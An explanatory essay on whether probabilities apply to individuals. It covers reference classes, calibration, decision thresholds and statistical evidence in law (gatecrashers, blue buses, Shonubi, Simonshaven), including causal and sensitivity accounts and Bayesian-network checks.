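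Even a complete record of one person's behaviour may not reveal a tendency. Dawid describes an urn with one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The long-run share of red draws is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. An observer who found 80% red might wrongly conclude that the urn had favoured red from the start. A criminal record may build up in the same way if each offence makes the next more likely.

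In the third view, a probability is a degree of belief, which people often explain as the odds at which someone would bet. It can apply to a single past event, and it depends on what the believer knows. A condition called exchangeability connects these beliefs to frequencies. A physician treats a series of patients as exchangeable if their order of arrival doesn't affect the probability she gives to any pattern of results. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone who treats a long series as exchangeable, and then learns its overall frequency, should adopt that frequency as the probability for each member.

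This condition is much easier to satisfy than the requirement that all patients be identical. The physician can know that patients differ, as long as she knows nothing about how this one differs from the rest. But the condition can fail as soon as she learns more. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of other students fail statistics. Someone who knows only one of these figures can reasonably use it as the probability that Karl will fail. Someone who knows both can't simply use either one, and has to work out how able Karl is and how hard the exam is.

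The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects rival views of probability as well as the frequency view. A propensity depends on how we describe the circumstances, and a degree of belief meant to follow the evidence depends on which evidence we include. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, so "the probability that she has A" is incomplete until we state what it is conditional on. Dawid reaches a similar view and denies that objective individual risks exist.

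A physician can accept that the probability depends on what she knows about the patient. Her 57.9% is the probability of A given the symptom, the positive test and the network's assumptions. In the earlier example where false positives were more common in older people, a colleague who also knew that the patient was over 60 would calculate 46.2%. The two physicians don't contradict each other, but the patient should prefer the second figure because it uses more of the available information.

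If a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, the 75% chance of winning already expresses all the uncertainty about the next card. In a 2007 paper on predicting violence, Hart, Michie and Cooke used this example to support attaching a wider margin of error to an individual's figure than to a group's. They gave a 95% interval of 74% to 76% for 10,000 deals, but 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid calls this a misuse of the interval formula, since the success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%.

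An interval makes sense for a proportion in a group that we have measured imperfectly. In the case of Ann's headache, Dawid and colleagues give a range when the question is about the group and a single average when it is about Ann.

### Three calibrated forecasters

It might seem that testing the forecasts would reveal a person's correct probability. Suppose that 1,000 people are at risk of a disease. Half have a 10% risk and half a 50% risk, and the numbers who fall ill match these risks exactly. Three forecasters know different amounts about them:

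| Forecaster | Forecast | People given it | Number who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell the halves apart | 30% | 1,000 | 300 |
| Can tell the halves apart | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| | 50% | 500 | 250 |
| Knows the future | 0% | 700 | 0 |
| | 100% | 300 | 300 |

All three forecasters are perfectly calibrated, yet they give forecasts of 30%, 10% and 100% for the same man in the low-risk half who later falls ill. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.42, 0.34 and 0, because the score improves when forecasts better separate people who fall ill from people who don't. It can show that the second forecaster's figures are more useful than the first's, but not that 10% was the man's true risk.

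Calibration guarantees only an average, but people easily expect more from it. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) discusses a passage that recommends calibrated networks for self-driving cars and automated diagnosis. A reader of that passage would probably conclude that calibration limits the risk of error in each particular situation.

Dawid considers a stricter test, in which the forecasts must match the frequencies in every subgroup the forecaster could identify from the available information. A forecaster who knows who belongs to which half and still says 30% for everyone fails this test. In 1982 Dawid proved that two forecasters who use the same information and both pass must agree more and more closely as their forecasts accumulate. But the theorem concerns an endless series of forecasts. Changing the forecasts for any finite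 number of people would not affect whether a forecaster passes, so the test cannot determine the probability for one person.

In 2023, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein published a practical method for reconciling rival models with a limited amount of data. If two models often disagree, the user collects the cases in which one gives a much higher probability than the other, and counts the outcomes. The models' average predictions for that group differ, so at least one must be wrong, and the user corrects it to match the outcomes. Repeating this eventually leaves two models that rarely disagree by much. A hospital can therefore avoid choosing blindly between two networks that disagree about thousands of patients. But the networks may still disagree about a particular patient, and a court with one defendant has no group of cases whose outcomes it can count.

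### How probable is probable enough?

Suppose we accept the 57.9% as the best available figure. Whether to act on it depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability of the hypothesis, b the benefit of acting if it is true, and c the harm of acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. Acting gains p × b on average and loses (1 − p) × c, so it is worthwhile when

p > c / (b + c)

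In the earlier treatment example, b was three units of health and c was one, which gives a threshold of 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%. Suppose instead that the treatment is an operation that also gives a patient with A three units but takes six from a patient without A. The threshold rises to 6 / (3 + 6), or 67%. At a probability of 57.9%, operating would change the patient's health by an average of 0.579 × 3 − 0.421 × 6 = −0.79 units, so the physician should give the drug if it is available but shouldn't operate.

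The same rule can set a standard of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces this use of decision theory to papers by Kaplan in 1968 and Cullison in 1969. Legal probabilists think probability theory is the right tool for weighing evidence at trial, and many of them treat the standard of proof as a probability threshold. In an ordinary civil claim, wrongly making the defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly leaving the claimant without compensation, so b and c are equal and the threshold is 50%. For criminal cases, an old legal saying is that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that c is ten times b, the threshold is 10 / 11, or about 91%. The 95% threshold that Fenton and colleagues used for the Simonshaven case implies that c is 19 times b.

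If courts convicted many defendants who were all exactly at the 91% threshold, one in 11 of them would be innocent. People who find this unacceptable can raise c, but no finite value of c brings the threshold to 100%. Courts using the 91% threshold wouldn't necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent person they convicted, because that ratio depends on who comes to trial and how strong the evidence is.

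### The gatecrashers

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a problem that changing the threshold doesn't seem to solve. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. Nobody issued tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, John, for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, which is above the civil threshold, yet holding him liable seems wrong. The organisers could also sue everyone else on the same evidence and win each time. They would collect 1,000 payments for 501 unpaid admissions, and the 499 people who had already paid would pay twice.

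A legal probabilist can reply that ruling against everyone produces fewer mistakes (499) than ruling for everyone (501). But the discomfort remains even when the probability is much higher. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a version in which only ten of the thousand spectators bought tickets. John is now 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, well above the 91% threshold for a criminal conviction. Most people would still refuse to convict him, although they would convict on a video recording that was no more reliable.

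In another standard example, a bus injures someone. In one version, a witness identifies it as belonging to the Blue Bus Company, and such identifications are right 70% of the time. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily rely on the witness but usually not on the market share. Enoch and Fisher note in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* that courts often treat statistical evidence as inadmissible even when it is exactly as probative as evidence about the individual. However, in *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan appeal court accepted evidence that Hertz owned 90% of the yellow trucks that carried its logo.

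One reply is that the witness is statistical evidence too. If she identified 100 buses in similar conditions, about 30 would belong to other companies. Ross makes the same point about eyewitnesses in general, whose reliability we could judge from the record of a reference class of people who testify. Ross also says that the literature has no clear definition of statistical evidence. Fingerprints also depend on general frequencies, because a match would prove little if half the population had the same print. Any theory of what is missing from the case against John therefore has to explain why these other kinds of evidence are acceptable.

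### Evidence that the act produced

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that population frequencies fall short because they lack a causal connection to the disputed event. The witness says "blue" because a blue bus was there, whereas the accident did not cause the company's market share. Similarly, John's climbing the fence might have caused a camera to record him, but it didn't cause the other 500 gatecrashers not to buy tickets.

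This account explains the intuition well, and it partly withstands the reply about fingerprints, because a finger left the mark even if the strength of the match depends on how rare the pattern is. But the court doesn't yet know whose finger it was. If the evidence counts as individual only when this defendant produced it, the court has to decide whether he is guilty before it can classify the evidence. If it is enough that he might have produced it, the court needs to know how probable that is, and so needs the frequencies again.

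Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge behind Thomson's account and instead ask whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose you have a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The draw has taken place, but you haven't seen the result. Most people would say that you don't know you have lost. If you had read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you would know, even if the chance of a misprint meant that the probability you had won was still one in a million. Only the belief based on the newspaper is sensitive, because if your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers, while the odds of the lottery would have been the same.

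A finding against the Blue Bus Company based on the witness's testimony is sensitive, because she would probably have testified differently if the bus had been red. A finding based on market share is not, because the company would still have owned 70% of the buses. The case against John also fails this test, because the court would have ruled against him even if he had paid. Unlike Thomson's requirement, sensitivity is compatible with witnesses and fingerprints being wrong at a known rate, as long as the evidence would probably have been different if the facts had been different.

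But sensitive evidence can still be weak. In the earlier example of an island with 10,000 people, a DNA match with a one-in-1,000 chance of error is highly sensitive, because the defendant would almost certainly not have matched if he hadn't left the DNA. Yet the probability that he left it is only 9%. Sensitivity can therefore be required in addition to the probability threshold, but it can't replace it.

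Enoch and colleagues also doubt that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask which legal system you would choose for your children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a fetish for knowledge, and they return to this worry in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that courts should care about a different property, safety, which is whether the verdict could easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against Pardo's proposal and question the legal value of safety too.

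Their own justification is practical. Suppose John is standing outside the stadium and knows that 98% of the spectators have climbed the fence. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has no legal incentive to buy one. Evidence that depends on what he does, such as a camera recording, restores that incentive. DNA evidence also preserves it, since offenders can rarely predict whether a sample from the scene will match their DNA.

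The argument from incentives is a good reason for a general rule against such verdicts, but it doesn't cover every case. Enoch and colleagues accept that someone deciding whether to commit a crime that nobody else would have committed needn't fear statistics about it. They also accept that the argument seems to count against evidence of motive, which courts routinely hear. Incentives explain even less about why it would be unfair to John if the court ruled against him once and nobody ever heard of it. The unfairness seems to be that nothing he did could have changed the verdict.

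### Belonging to the wrong group

Another objection is that no single group is the right one to count. Charles Shonubi was arrested at a New York airport in 1991 and convicted of smuggling heroin. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips. To estimate this, the prosecution used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Colyvan, Regan and Ferson asked in the title of a 2001 article whether it is a crime to belong to a reference class. Shonubi belonged to many other classes, and the choice of class could add years to his sentence.

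The philosopher Renée Bolinger gives a version of the gatecrasher case in which different classes give conflicting probabilities. Only ten of the 1,000 spectators paid. Ten spectators are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is both a former Scout and a Canadian. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if we count everyone, 10% if we count only the Scouts and 33% if we count only the Canadians.

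If Alfred is the only person in both groups, however, he must have paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in total, so one of them must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Looking at the groups together can therefore resolve a conflict that no single group resolves, and a network is meant to do this when several traits are parents of one node. Usually the counts don't determine the answer, and the builder has to assume how the traits combine.

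Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo extended the objection in 2007 from statistics about groups to any attempt to quantify the value of evidence. A witness who is right 70% of the time in general might be right 90% of the time in daylight and 50% of the time with moving buses. Allen and Pardo would rather have courts compare the explanations that each side offers. If they are right, the objection applies equally to the witness, so it can't explain what is special about the case against John. Enoch and colleagues leave it aside for this reason. In Cohen's original version, the court knows only that John was at the rodeo, so there is no rival class, and the verdict still seems wrong.

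Comparing explanations also relies on general frequencies. In a murder case from Venray, the Dutch Supreme Court allowed courts to reject a defendant's story as implausible even when no evidence refutes it. Jellema (2019), in *Case comment*, interprets such a rejection partly as a judgement that the story has a low prior probability. The story might, for example, conflict with the generalisation that innocent bystanders don't run away from the police. A judge who relies on that generalisation is using a rough frequency for a reference class without writing it down.

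Enoch and colleagues also answer the charge that courts relying on statistics would be punishing people for belonging to a group. They argue that such a court punishes the defendant for the crime, just as a court that relies on a fingerprint punishes him for the crime and not for having that fingerprint. They are right about what the punishment is for, but an innocent man convicted because of his nationality has a complaint that an innocent man convicted on a witness's mistaken testimony lacks, because the court would treat everyone else of his nationality with the same suspicion.

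### How legal probabilists reply

Some probabilists deny that the probability against John is 50.1%. The legal scholar David Kaye argued that the organisers' failure to offer any other evidence counts against them. Suppose that organisers who sue a real gatecrasher can produce a witness or a photograph half of the time, but can never do so against someone who paid. The absence of such evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and the probability that John didn't pay falls from 50.1% to 33%. This is a good answer in practice, where someone has usually failed to look for other evidence. It doesn't answer the version of the problem in which everyone knows that no other evidence could exist, or the one that starts from 99%.

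Others keep probability but give up the simple threshold. Urbaniak develops a Bayesian account in which the court assesses whole narratives of what happened. This can explain why the count at the rodeo isn't enough, since it supports no narrative of what John did. Doubts about reference classes evidently don't force anyone to give up probability in court, since Mark Colyvan, who had been one of the critics in the Shonubi debate, published a qualified defence of legal probabilism with Brian Hedden in 2019.

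In their 2026 defence of subjective probability, Bozza, Taroni and Aitken answer the reference-class objection better than they answer Cohen's. If a probability expresses what the judge knows, no single group has to be the right one. But a judge who knows only that John was one of 1,000 people who got in, and that 501 of them didn't pay, should be 50.1% sure that John didn't pay, and that doesn't seem enough to hold him liable. Di Bello's 2026 distinction between what happened and who did it is more helpful here. The count proves that 501 people got in without paying, but nothing connects any of those acts to John.

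The probabilists have a stronger argument that courts can't ignore base rates altogether. Suppose that the Blue Bus Company owns only 10% of the buses, and the witness, who identifies the colour correctly 70% of the time whatever the colour, says the bus was blue. Out of 100 buses, she would call 7 of the 10 blue ones blue, but also 27 of the 90 others. The probability that the bus was blue is therefore 7/34, or about 21%. A court that excluded the market share as "mere statistics" and trusted the witness would find against a company that is probably not responsible.

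### Why doctors can act on base rates

Nobody objects when a physician treats a patient partly because A is common in the patient's age group. Enoch and colleagues discuss this as a possible counterexample to their theory, and reply that being willing to act on a probability is different from claiming to know. A physician who gives a drug at a 57.9% probability of A isn't asserting that the patient has A, whereas a court that convicts a man asserts that he committed the crime and blames him for it.

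Medicine and law also differ in who is harmed by a mistake and who benefits from the practice. If a physician is wrong, the harm falls on the same patient who stood to benefit, and she can refuse the treatment. A court that convicts an innocent man harms him largely for the benefit of others, and he can't refuse. Incentives matter less in medicine, since a disease doesn't become more common because doctors expect it. Where these conditions don't hold, using base rates is a problem in medicine as well. A doctor who withheld painkillers from a patient because people from her neighbourhood often abuse them would be treating her much as a court would treat John.

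Courts accept population frequencies when the dispute is about a risk that someone took. Fenton and Neil (2010), in *Comparing risks of alternative medical diagnosis using Bayesian arguments*, describe a case in which they advised the claimant's lawyers. A diabetic patient had an eye problem caused by a nerve condition that usually clears up by itself but occasionally has a fatal cause. The hospital could have used a non-invasive scan, but it chose a catheter test that carries a 1% risk of stroke in diabetics, and the patient had a stroke.

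The experts imagined a million similar patients. On the claimant's assumptions, about 2,311 would die with the scan (0.23%), while 14,952 would die or have a stroke with the catheter test (1.5%). The defence argued that an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), one of the possible dangerous causes, could be 20 times as common as the claimant said, and that the scan could miss more of the large ones. The catheter test was still riskier on those assumptions. The High Court accepted the claimant's case and awarded significant damages. The question was what the doctors should have told and offered such a patient before anyone knew the outcome, and the frequencies were the best evidence on that.

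Decisions about parole and compulsory treatment fall between diagnosis and verdict. One program for assessing the risk of violence gives forecasts such as a 26% chance that a person will commit a violent act within several months. The act hasn't happened, so it can't have left any evidence, and the decision-maker has to rely on frequencies or intuition. Dawid would trust such a forecast only if the same forecaster's earlier ones had matched the outcomes. He also suggests that the law could specify which characteristics a forecast may use. Such a rule would make forecasts somewhat less accurate for the individual, but it would let people check the figures and publicly debate whether, say, a prisoner's postcode should count.

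### Finding the traces in the graph

A Bayesian network for a criminal case contains more than a count of people like the defendant. If its arrows are causal, it also separates the two kinds of evidence in this dispute. The nodes that follow from "the defendant did it" along the arrows are traces of the act, such as blood on his clothes or a witness's report, which might have been different if he hadn't done it. His motive, his opportunity and the number of people at the scene come before that node and would have been the same either way.

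Suppose the rodeo had issued tickets, 80% of people who paid could still show theirs, and no gatecrasher could. John has no ticket. Having no ticket is five times as probable for a gatecrasher as for someone who paid, so the probability that John is a gatecrasher rises from 50.1% to 83%. The 50.1% still contributes to the answer, but the verdict now also depends on John's lack of a ticket, which he could have changed by paying.

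Adding a trace isn't always enough to justify a verdict. Take the version in which 99% of the spectators are gatecrashers, and suppose that a witness saw John arrive. Whether he paid or climbed the fence, she has an 80% chance of reporting it correctly, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of four for or against guilt. If she says he climbed the fence, the probability of guilt is 99.7%. If she says he paid, it is still 96%. A court with a 91% threshold would convict him whatever she said.

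A judge can check for this by reversing the findings that are traces of the act and running the network again. If the probability of guilt stays above the threshold, the conviction rests on the group the defendant belongs to. A low prior makes such a conviction much less likely. On the island, where each person's prior probability of guilt is one in 10,000, no defendant can come near the threshold without strong evidence that connects him to the crime.

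The Simonshaven network starts with a probability of about 1% that the husband is guilty, but evidence of his motive and physical capability then multiplies the odds of guilt by 25. He would have had the same troubled marriage and the same strength if someone else had killed his wife. This evidence raises the probability because men with those characteristics kill their wives more often than other men do. Without it, the same later steps would give a final probability of about 10% instead of 74%. The law allows courts to consider motive, and they would be foolish to ignore it. But a defence lawyer could fairly point out that most of the case against the husband in this network depends on his marriage and his strength.
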